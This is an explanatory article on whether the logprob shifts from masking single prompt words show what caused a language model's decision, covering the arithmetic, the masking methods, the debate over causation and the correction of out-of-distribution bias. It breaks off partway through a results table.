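# Whether logprob shifts from masking single words show what caused a language model's decision

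## How a single-word masking test works

A single-word masking test is used to find which words in a prompt a language model's answer depends on. The tester records the probability the model gives to its answer, removes or replaces one word of the prompt, then runs the model again and records the probability of the same answer. The change in probability is the word's score. The tester repeats this for every word, and people often interpret the highest-scoring words as the reasons for the model's decision. Researchers disagree about whether the scores support that interpretation.

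The idea came from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, 2016) applied the idea to neural language processing by erasing words from sentences about films. Captum, Meta AI's open-source library for explaining models, now offers the test as a ready-made function, described in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Jiang, Lei and colleagues (*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, 2026) use the test to look for words that divert a model's step-by-step reasoning.

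### From a prompt to a logprob

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is often a whole word with its leading space, but it can also be a piece of a word. Miglani and colleagues mention that a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may break "spending" into "_sp" and "ending". A tester may therefore have to mask several tokens together to mask one word.

Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this next-token distribution with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and has the model compute a new distribution for the next position.

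The probabilities start out as logits. A logit is a raw score, which may be any positive or negative number, and the last layer of the network produces one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary held only two tokens, "approve" with a logit of 2.0 and "deny" with a logit of 0.6. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.82, which add up to 9.21, so "approve" gets a probability of 7.39 / 9.21 = 0.80 and "deny" gets 0.20. Each exponential is divided by the same total, so raising the logit of "deny" lowers the probability of "approve" even if the logit of "approve" stays the same.

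A logprob is the natural logarithm of such a probability, and its unit is the nat. The logprob of "approve" here is ln 0.80, or about −0.22. As OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains, a logprob of 0.0 corresponds to a probability of 100 percent, and every other logprob is negative. The difference between two logprobs gives the ratio of their probabilities, so a fall of about 0.69 nats means the probability has halved, whether it went from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001.

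Many answers are longer than one token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* must first produce "Charles" and then, given "Charles", produce "Darwin". The probability of the full answer is the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of their logprobs. If the model generates freely from the masked prompt, it may write a different answer, leaving no second logprob for the original answer. Testers avoid this problem with teacher forcing, in which they feed in the original answer token by token and record the probability the model gives each token, whether or not it would have produced that token itself.

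Tests differ in how they combine the logprobs of an answer's tokens. Miglani and colleagues add them up, while Jiang and colleagues average them, and the two results look very different for long answers. Jiang and colleagues examine prompt words whose removal shifts the average by at least 0.1 nats. Over a 100-token response, a shift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, which changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 22,000.

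### How a decision is read off

A language model only produces tokens, so the tester has to write a prompt that makes one of them count as the decision. To classify a sentence as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the text 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Another of their prompts lists the permitted answers as (P) and (N) and ends with an open parenthesis, so almost nothing fits next except P or N. The same method works for yes or no, approve or deny, and the name of a software agent's next action.

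Logprobs show how strongly the model favored its choice over the alternatives. In an example from Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, the token "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" has −4.8219 and "Negative" has −5.6293, or probabilities of roughly 98, 0.8 and 0.4 percent. A strongly favored answer can still be wrong. OpenAI asked a model whether an article on Ada Lovelace fully answered a question. The article covered the question only in part, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59 percent.

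If a model writes out its reasoning before it decides, the tester also has to choose which part of the output to score. Jiang and colleagues score the whole response, including the reasoning. The tester could instead hold the reasoning fixed and score only the final verdict, but the reasoning may already state the conclusion, so masking a word in the prompt may barely change the verdict's logprob.

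### The shift and its sign

The score for word *i* is the logprob shift:

shift(i) = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt with word i masked)

A positive shift means that masking the word made the answer less likely, and a negative shift means that masking it made the answer more likely. Miglani and colleagues define the score by the same subtraction, as do Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, for removing several pieces of text at once. Other papers define it differently, so readers have to check which definition a published score uses. Jiang and colleagues drop the sign because they take a change in either direction to show that the response depends on the word. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, subtract a rival answer's shift from the answer's shift, which with logprobs gives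 the change in log-odds between the two answers.

The sign of a score can be its most useful part. Li and colleagues used words with strongly negative scores to diagnose errors. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which the dataset labels as strongly positive, their model did better without "bonehead", presumably because it treated the word as an insult. But Li and colleagues, like Zeiler and Fergus, scored the correct label. Explaining a model's decision means scoring the answer the model gave, even if that answer was wrong.

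An invented example shows the arithmetic. A bank asks a model to approve or deny a loan on the strength of one sentence, "Applicant has steady income and one missed payment", and the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.80. The tester deletes "steady" and runs the model again. The probability is now 0.60, and the shift is ln 0.80 − ln 0.60 = −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29 nats. Repeating this for the other seven words might give the following:

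| Deleted word | P(approve) after deletion | Shift in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| has | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| steady | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| income | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| and | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| one | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| missed | 0.91 | −0.13 |
| payment | 0.84 | −0.05 |

"Approve" stays above one half in every row of this table, so no single deletion changes the decision, though most people would take the table to mean that the model approved the loan because the income was steady and in spite of the missed payment. Jiang and colleagues report a case in which a deletion did change the model's choice. Partway through an answer, their model gave "complete" a 14.4 percent probability of being the next word. When they deleted an earlier "and", that probability fell to 8.5 percent, a shift of 0.53 nats, and "significant", which stayed at 12.1 percent, became the most likely next word. If the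 second most likely word had been at 5 percent, the same shift would not have changed the choice.

### Ways to mask a word

"Masked" in the formula can mean several kinds of edit. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compare five in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*: deletion, placeholder, zero vector, attention masking and marginalisation. Two others are also used with current models.

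- Deletion: cut the word's tokens out, which makes the prompt shorter.
- Placeholder: put a special mask token where the word stood.
- Replacement: put in another word of the same kind, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast".
- Zero vector: keep the position, but set the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model to zeros.
- Attention masking: leave the text alone and block attention, the operation that carries information between positions, from drawing on the word.
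- Cache zeroing: set to zero the stored vectors through which the word feeds into later steps of generation.
- Marginalisation: average the model's prediction over the words that could have stood there, weighted by how probable each one is.

The size of the shift depends on the masking method. Deleting "steady" from the loan sentence removes the information about how regular the income is. Replacing it with "irregular" adds unfavourable information, and P(approve) might fall to 0.35, a shift of 0.83 nats. Marginalisation would give another figure. If the rest of the sentence makes "steady" 50 percent likely in that slot, "low" 30 percent and "no" 20 percent, and P(approve) is 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 with each of them, the average is 0.56 and the shift is 0.36 nats. Each of the three methods compares the prompt with a different alternative, so none of the figures is the true influence of "steady".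 As Hase and colleagues point out, a word is only important relative to some such alternative. Several of the edits also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

Marginalisation is the most elaborate method on the list. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposed it for language to avoid unnatural inputs, after similar work on images. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) apply it to current generative models. These models predict each token only from the text before it, so they do not directly provide the probability of "steady" given the words on both sides. The researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate that probability from those the model does provide, then sum over every token in the vocabulary. This takes far more computation than deletion, which needs one extra run per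 word.

### Three claims a reader might draw

Someone who sees 0.29 next to "steady" might conclude that the word is associated with approval, that masking it makes approval less likely, or that the model used the word to arrive at "approve". People often don't distinguish these claims when they talk about models, but each needs different evidence.

The claim of association is that the model has learned from its training text that prompts containing "steady" tend to go with "approve". Miglani and colleagues mostly describe their results in these terms. They study a prompt about a lawyer called Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, using a method related to the single-word test that averages over many combinations of masked words. They find that "Dave" and "His" push the model towards "golfing" and away from "cooking" as his hobbies, and they call such patterns "learned associations". Shilpika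 and colleagues are stricter and explicitly say that their score is not a claim about the model's decision process.

To claim that a word has an effect is to claim that one edit to one prompt changes the probability of the answer. This is narrower than claiming an association across many prompts, but also stronger, because an association can exist without an effect. If applicants with steady incomes also tend to have high ones, "steady" and "approve" will occur together across a thousand prompts even if the model responds only to the amount. In that case, masking "steady" will have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence this way, saying that tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. Jiang and colleagues likewise write that the influence of a word "is established by measurement".

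People who ask why a model decided something usually want the claim about process. For the loan, the claim would be that somewhere between prompt and answer the model treated "steady" as evidence that the applicant can repay, and that this contributed to "approve". Hase and colleagues argue that a typical person expects an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to interpret a word as evidence for or against a decision. The literature has encouraged this expectation from early on. Li and colleagues, for example, presented erasure as a source of "clear explanations about neural model decisions".

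Deleting "and" changed the model's next word, but it is hard to see "and" as evidence for anything. Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate 150 words whose deletion had changed a prediction even though the model, when asked, answered that it would not. The raters found 87 percent of them superfluous to the reasoning. Perhaps the model relies on words that should not matter, as Jiang and colleagues believe. Or perhaps deleting a conjunction leaves a broken sentence, and the model responds to the break. The measured shift would be the same either way, so it can't show which process produced it. The four views of the test differ over which of the three claims it supports.

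## The view that a shift is causal evidence because masking is an experiment

On this view, a logprob shift deserves the same trust as the result of any other controlled experiment, because the tester changed only one thing and measured what happened. The 0.29 nats next to "steady" is then the effect of deleting "steady" from that prompt, not just a correlation, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the deletion to check it.

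Masking is better than most experiments in one respect, because the tester can run a language model on the same prompt with and without the word and see both outcomes. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same between runs. Medical trials have to compare groups of patients, and assign the drug at random to keep the groups alike, because a doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees how the same patient would have done without it. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) uses paired prompts to test the effect of politeness. The researchers pair each polite prompt with a version that isn't polite, or the reverse, send both to GPT-4-Turbo and compare the lengths of the responses.

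The design also deals with confounders, which are factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, applicants with a steady income may also have high earnings. A tester deletes "steady" from a prompt regardless of the applicant's earnings, and any information about earnings stays in the prompt. Causal inference has separate notation for observing a value and setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome in cases where X happens to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x. *Null importance* (2026), a paper on what it means for a feature to be irrelevant to an outcome, uses the second expression to define a feature as causally relevant if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the outcome. A masking test sets the value and reads the new distribution directly from the model.

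The same prompt can give slightly different logprobs on each run, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order and round as they go. Shilpika and colleagues note this problem and used deterministic settings to prevent it. A tester who can't do that can run the unedited prompt several times to see how much the logprob varies. If it varies by 0.01 nats, the 0.29 shift from masking "steady" is still much larger than that variation, but the 0.01 shift from masking "Applicant" can't be distinguished from it.

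### Measures that only associate

Researchers have debated this distinction for years in simpler models, such as those that compute credit scores from a table of applicants. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an explanation should describe what happens when someone intervenes on an input, and that averages over naturally occurring cases can mislead because inputs share common causes.

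The model in the earlier example responds only to the size of an applicant's income. Suppose it gives "approve" a probability of 0.90 if the income is high and 0.30 if it is low, and that 80 percent of applicants with steady incomes have high incomes, compared with 30 percent of those with irregular incomes. P(approve) then averages 0.78 for the steady group and 0.48 for the irregular group. A score based on the difference between those averages is 0.30 for "steady", although swapping "steady" for "irregular" in any single prompt doesn't change P(approve).

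According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional scores to interventional ones for risk management, because interventions can create combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that some researchers want to credit a feature that merely stands in for another. An auditor checking whether decisions track a protected characteristic through a proxy would want this too. But someone asking how a particular word affected a particular answer is asking about an intervention.

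The Bayes-rule score of Shilpika and colleagues is the logprob shift under marginalisation, but it also measures how much learning the answer changes the log probability of the word. In the earlier example, "steady" had a 50 percent chance of filling its slot, and P(approve) was 0.80 with it and 0.56 on average. Learning that the answer was "approve" raises the chance of "steady" to 0.50 × 0.80 / 0.56, or 71.4 percent, and ln(0.714 / 0.50) is 0.36 nats, the same as the shift. The score is symmetrical in word and answer, as a measure of association should be, but causation runs only from the prompt to the answer.

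Yet to compute the score, the researchers run the model with each alternative token in the slot and the rest of the prompt unchanged. A defender of the experimental view could fairly call that an average over many replacement experiments, and a word with no effect on the model's output would score zero. Shilpika and colleagues also used a score to choose a direct edit to a prompt. A small Llama model had given a muddled answer to a prompt that opened with "Passage" and asked about the Cassini space probe. The token "age" had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence" in its place. The researchers got a coherent answer when they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", and the same answer when they changed it to "Passentence".

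Attention weights are further from an experiment, because a tester can read them from a single run without editing anything. They set how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one, and each of a model's many attention heads has its own. Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked at three heads in Phi-3.5-mini as it answered a question about a kicker's field goals. One head gave high weight to "27", "21" and "25", the distances in yards, while the other two gave high weight to words that seemed unrelated to the question. For this model, an average over all heads was a poor predictor of the effects of removing words. The researchers then learned a separate coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals per example. The weighted combination predicted the effects of new removals about as well as methods that test many removals on every new example. So attention can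 be a good guide to influence, but learning how to weight the heads took about 64,000 masking experiments.

### How often models deny a word's influence

Jiang and colleagues build on the experimental view. They take the measured influence of a word as given and ask whether the model recognises it. They tested Qwen-3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion, using questions from GSM8K (school maths problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

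Their first measure concerns one generated word at a time. They take a word from the model's written reasoning, delete one of the words before it and compare the model's next-token distributions with and without the deleted word. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × ln(P / M) over the vocabulary. The JSD is zero if the two distributions are identical and reaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, if they have no token in common. It covers every token the model might have produced, while a logprob shift covers only one. If "approve" and "deny" were the only possible tokens, deleting "steady" would move the distribution from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.40, for a JSD of 0.024 nats. The logprob shift of "approve" for the same deletion is 0.29, so values on the two scales can't be compared directly.

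In the two cases that Jiang and colleagues plot, the JSD has isolated spikes rather than falling smoothly for words further back, as it would if influence simply faded with distance. A high JSD can still come from tokens that were never likely to be chosen, so the researchers add a stricter condition. They call a deleted word a pivot word if deleting it changes which token is most likely, and the word that the model actually wrote is the most likely token either before or after the deletion.

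The number of runs needed to test every pair of words grows with the square of the response's length. The second measure, the per-token shift of the whole response with its threshold of 0.1 nats, needs fewer runs because it requires only one deletion per prompt word.

For each influential word the researchers then asked the same model whether deleting it would make a difference. At the level of single generated words, the Qwen models answered no for between 31.3 and 79.7 percent of pivot words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for between 10.7 and 46.4 percent. For whole responses the percentages were as follows, with the number of influential words in brackets:

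| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 30.0 (293) | 68.0 (269) | 46.0 (137) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.5 (174) | 18.0 (50) | 25.0 (8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7 (102) | 26.5 (226) | 41.2 (119) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.1 (158) | 19.8 (308) | 9.1 (154) |

Jiang and colleagues say that Qwen models deny influence more often than Gemma models on both measures. For whole responses, however, Qwen-3.5-9B has a lower denial rate than either Gemma model on TruthfulQA. The rates also depend on the threshold. At 0.5 nats per token, the rate for Qwen-3.5-4B on TruthfulQA falls from 68.0 to 29.4 percent, and Gemma-3-27B doesn't deny the influence of any of the 24 words that remain. Models generally deny influence more often when the shift is smaller, except for Qwen-3.5-9B on GSM8K, whose rate rises to 44.2 percent at this threshold.

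Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt could have affected the denial rates for whole responses. It told the model that numbers are almost always necessary and that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, so a model that follows these instructions will deny the influence of "and" whatever it would have answered otherwise. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, had a similar problem with a prompt that hinted at "no change", and repeated the question in four other wordings. Jiang and colleagues haven't tried a neutral wording.

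The question about single generated words is more neutral, but the models' answers may not show much self-knowledge. GPT-5.6, a Gemini model and human annotators judged the same pivot words and agreed substantially with the models' own verdicts (Cohen's kappa was between 0.55 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). None of these judges could look inside the model. They, and probably the model too, may have relied on a general sense of which words ought to matter.

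If the view is right, a model's description of its own sensitivity is irrelevant to the measured shifts.

### Suppressing the word with the largest shift

If shifts measure influence, a tester should be able to use them to predict the result of a new experiment. Jiang and colleagues ran such an experiment on GSM8K and on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. They generated a response and computed the shift for each prompt word by deleting that word. Then they chose one word, set its stored vectors to zero, and had the model write a new response from the start. Zeroing a word's vectors is a different edit from deleting the word, which raises its own questions. They also measured a different outcome, the percentage of correct answers.

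| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B, AQUA-RAT | Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-12B, AQUA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 65.4 |
| Largest shift | 44.2 | 60.6 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| Random candidate | 73.5 | 68.5 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| Largest shift among words judged necessary | 71.7 | 64.3 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| Largest shift among words judged inert | 81.2 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 67.3 |

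Suppressing the word with the largest shift lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's score on GSM8K by 28.1 points, while suppressing a random candidate made almost no difference. Gemma-3-12B's score on GSM8K fell by 18.6 points. On AQUA-RAT, the two models lost 9.1 and 5.2 points, respectively. In all four cases, suppressing the word with the largest shift reduced the score more than suppressing a random one, as the experimental view predicts.

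This is less impressive if the top-ranked words were numbers from the problem, as Jiang and colleagues think they often were. Anyone could predict without logprobs that a model will struggle with a problem containing "Tom has 3 apples" once the 3 is removed.

The table gives reason to suspect that suppressing numbers explains much of the fall. On any question, the judge must have called the word with the largest shift either necessary or inert, so suppressing it should give the same result as one of the last two rows. For Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, those rows show 71.7 and 81.2 percent accuracy, which means at least 52.9 percent of the questions were answered correctly in both. Suppressing the word with the largest shift should have left at least that many correct, but it left only 44.2 percent. The rows therefore can't all have drawn on the same list of words. In other comparisons, Jiang and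 colleagues mention a guard that keeps numbers out of the candidates. If that guard applied to every row except "largest shift", the gap between 44.2 and 73.5 percent partly reflects the difference between losing a number and losing an ordinary word.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem because it suppresses only words judged inert. Averaged over the same two models and two datasets, suppressing the inert word with the largest shift raised accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 1.5 for a random inert word and 0.7 for the one with the smallest shift. These differences are modest, and when the researchers repeated their main experiment with random sampling, accuracies typically varied by up to 2 points between runs. Still, the gains are in the order that the shifts predict. On GSM8K, suppressing a single supposedly inert word changed Qwen-3.5-4B's final answer in 23.0 percent of the questions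 where the researchers intervened. The answer went from wrong to right in 13.5 percent and from right to wrong in 4.6 percent.

This is decent evidence that a larger shift goes with a larger effect when someone interferes with the word in another way. But the size of the shift doesn't show whether the word's influence is good or bad. The biggest gains and the biggest losses both came from words with large shifts, and Jiang and colleagues needed the judge's verdicts to separate them.

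### Removal as the answer key for self-explanations

Some researchers trust removal experiments enough to grade other explanations by them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a hint that named one of the four options at random. They ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed. Then they trained models to predict, from the question and hint alone, whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be. They counted an explanation as wrong if it disagreed with the result of the removal experiment.

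After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the behavior of its original version exactly right in 83.4 percent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, was right in 58.1 percent, and Qwen without training was right in 8.9 percent. The untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had built the set so that about half of the hints changed the answer. When the two models were trained to predict Llama instead, Llama was right in 63.8 percent of cases and Qwen in 56.7 percent. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, which training can bring out.

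The answer key is the interesting part for the experimental view because it records whether the answer changed when the hint was removed, for example from B to C, whereas a model's account of itself may be plausible but false. The experiment is also easier to interpret than a single-word test, because removing a whole hint leaves an ordinary exam question and the researchers scored a change of answer rather than a shift in logprob. However, they describe what their models learn as "decision rules", which claims more than the answer key shows. A model that predicts the result of a removal has learned what effect the hint has on the answer, but it may not have learned how the hint produces that effect.

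### Where association comes back

An experiment on one prompt supports a claim about that prompt. People usually want to make a broader claim, such as that the model generally favours applicants with steady incomes, and the experiment may not rule out confounders for that claim.

The mean shift of "steady" over 100 prompts is a fair average effect for those prompts. Comparing it with the mean shift of another word is observational, even though each shift came from an experiment, because nobody assigned the words to their prompts at random. Suppose "steady" averages 0.30 nats and mostly occurs in one-line applications, while "reliable" averages 0.10 and occurs in long ones. A single word may matter more in a short prompt, and the two words might have equal shifts if they changed places. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same difficulty for texts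 shown to people, where unmeasured features of a text can be correlated with the one under study and also affect the response.

Researchers can partly adjust for such differences. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses the edits that automatic tools make to try to improve a prompt, and reweights the data to allow for differences between the prompts before each edit. According to the paper, the tools' earlier steps and edits that change several features at once may still distort the estimates, which it calls "adjusted associational contrasts rather than causal effects".

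Generalising from a word to its meaning causes a different problem. Deleting the token "steady" from a prompt is a precise edit, but removing the information that the income is steady is not, because the same information could be worded as "regular", "dependable" or "the same every month", and each wording might move the answer by a different amount. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that any edit to a prompt bundles the variable of interest with the language that carries it, so the effect of the variable itself has no unique value. Its suggested remedies include specifying the edit more narrowly and showing that the effect stays stable across several wordings, neither of which a single deletion does.

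*Null importance* defines a feature as causally irrelevant only if no change from any value to any other affects the outcome. One clear shift is therefore enough to establish that the model is sensitive to what is in that position. A shift of zero proves much less, since deleting "steady" might have no effect even if replacing it with "irregular" would make the model reject the application.

A word can influence a decision without being relevant to it, though people tend to assume otherwise. Jiang and colleagues mix up influence and relevance in their prompt about whole responses. They ask whether the response uses the word's "value, quantity, or specific meaning" and then treat a no as a denial that removing the word would change anything. A model could correctly answer no about the word "and" even though deleting it shifted the logprob. Li, Guo and colleagues found a starker case. Their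 hint for Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", and it still changed the model's answer often enough to be useful for training.

A passage can also be relevant without having any measured influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish passages that influence a statement from passages that support it. If a model has already learned a fact in training, removing the document that confirms it may change nothing. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a puzzle about the rates at which workers produce pieces, with the answer to be given in hours. The model answered 1 in all five samples. When the researchers removed the request to convert the units, all five answers changed, four of them to 60. When they removed the size of the puzzle and the workers' rates, which are needed to solve it, only one of the five answers changed. The model had nothing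 left to calculate, so it guessed a small number of hours, usually 1.

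## The view that a shift measures the damaged prompt as much as the missing word

Deleting "income" from the loan sentence leaves "Applicant has steady and one missed payment". The model has lost a piece of information, but it also has to respond to a sentence that nobody would write. Critics of the single-word test argue that the 0.19-nat shift for "income" combines both effects, and that the tester can't tell how much comes from each. They call the broken sentence an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the text the model learned from. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to treat such an input as the original sentence with one fact missing.

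In 2020, *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* raised the problem for text, using a comma as an example. A sentiment classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When the researchers replaced the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space, the probability fell to 0.890. The odds of "positive" dropped from about 47:1 to about 8:1, although a comma expresses no opinion about a film. The researchers cite earlier evidence that neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. If so, masking will make unimportant words look important.

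### Splitting the shift into two terms

Suppose the tester could write a natural prompt, one that lacks the word's content but otherwise reads like ordinary text. The shift would then be the sum of two terms:

shift = content term + damage term

content term = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | natural prompt)

damage term = log p(answer | natural prompt) − log p(answer | masked prompt)

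The logprob under the natural prompt cancels when the two terms are added, so the equation holds whatever that logprob is. For the same reason, one masked run can't separate the terms. The tester knows the logprobs under the full and masked prompts, which determine the sum, but hasn't measured the logprob under the natural prompt. The 0.19 nats for "income" could be 0.19 from content and none from damage, or 0.02 from content and 0.17 from damage.

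An extra run with a natural prompt that omits the word can estimate how much of the shift came from the damage. Deleting "and" from the loan sentence produced a shift of 0.08 nats. A natural version without "and" is "Applicant has steady income. One missed payment." If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.79 for that prompt, the content term is 0.01 and the damage term is 0.07, so nearly all of the shift came from the break in the sentence. But the tester had to choose that wording, and another natural version might split the shift differently.

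The damage also varies between words. Deleting "steady" leaves "Applicant has income and one missed payment", which is grammatical, while deleting "income" leaves an adjective with no noun. Comparing their shifts of 0.29 and 0.19 is therefore not a fair way to judge how much each word matters. A shift near zero is also ambiguous, because the damage can move the logprob in the opposite direction from the missing word and cancel out its effect.

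### Confidence in nonsense

Damage doesn't always make a model less confident. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which scores the words of an input, removes the least important one, and repeats this for as long as the model keeps its prediction. They also used a search that considered several removals at each step to find the shortest possible remainder. If importance scores worked as people expect, the remaining words should justify the answer.

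The procedure often left a few words that made no sense to people, yet the models remained about as confident as before. In one example, confidence in the answer "yellow" fell from 0.827 to 0.819. Average confidence fell slightly on SQuAD (questions about a passage) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), and it rose on VQA (questions about images).

Input reduction shows that a model can be confident about text that gives a person no grounds for the answer. It doesn't show that models usually stay confident when words are removed at random, because it looks for inputs on which the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues relate the confidence on reduced inputs to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model fail, and to poor calibration. To correct it, they fine-tuned the models to spread their probability more evenly over the possible answers when given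 a reduced input, which did not lower accuracy on ordinary examples.

### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase and colleagues developed the argument furthest for text. In their causal diagram, a word's importance score depends on what the trained model learned from its data, as people expect, but also on the model prior and the random seed. The prior is the set of tendencies that the designers' choices give the model before any training, and the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The data limit the influence of the prior and seed on familiar inputs, but nothing does so on inputs unlike anything in the data.

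Their thought experiment uses a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the tester replaces it with a mask token, so every score depends partly on what the model predicts when the mask token is its only input. The mask token never appeared in training, so the model can't have learned that prediction from data. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "good" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.85, the shift for "good" is 0.59 nats in the first and 0.06 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

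Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. On this account, the score is a correct measurement, but people misread it as a measure of what the model learned about the word.

Their experiments suggest that the edit itself can matter a great deal. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers with ten random seeds each. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, using different masking methods on the same tokens. BERT's accuracy on film reviews was up to 10.45 points lower when they set the tokens' vectors to zero than when they used a mask token. Both edits withhold the same tokens, so the loss of those tokens can't explain the gap.

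The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, includes masked text in the training data so that it is no longer unusual input for the model. For each training example, the researchers add a copy with the same label and 50 to 95 percent of its tokens masked at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. In tests with BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between masking methods almost disappeared.

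Retraining also changed how much the words seemed to matter. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers sampled sets of words at random and kept the sets whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. The average drop was 55.8 points for the standard models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Unfamiliar text probably accounts for much of the difference, but the retrained models had also practised guessing the label from fragments, which would make any removal less harmful. These experiments removed many words at once from inputs to small classifiers, so they show that the damage can be large, but not how large it is when a tester deletes one word from a long prompt to a current model.

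### Measuring and correcting missingness bias

Researchers use the term missingness bias for masking's tendency to push a model towards a particular answer. Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied it in image models, where testers can't simply remove pixels and often black them out instead. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example in which an image model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

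To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs:

missingness bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on unmasked inputs)

If a loan model approves 60 percent of complete applications and 90 percent of masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4), or 0.23 nats. The measure assumes that masking should not change how often the model gives each answer, which is questionable if the masked words contain the evidence for one of the answers. A careful model might reject most applications without evidence of income, and the measure would count this as bias. The measure can also miss damage, because a model that wrongly switched equal numbers of applicants in each direction would score zero.

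The correction, called MCal, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its logits:

corrected logits = W × logits + b

W is a matrix and b a list of constants, with one row or entry per class, so a question with four options needs only 20 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues fit these numbers on pairs of masked and unmasked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the original prediction for the unmasked one. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. The researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of masked words, because the bias depends strongly on that fraction.

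For text, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing up to 90 percent of the words with a placeholder. The figures below are averages over the different fractions of words replaced, and lower is better.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
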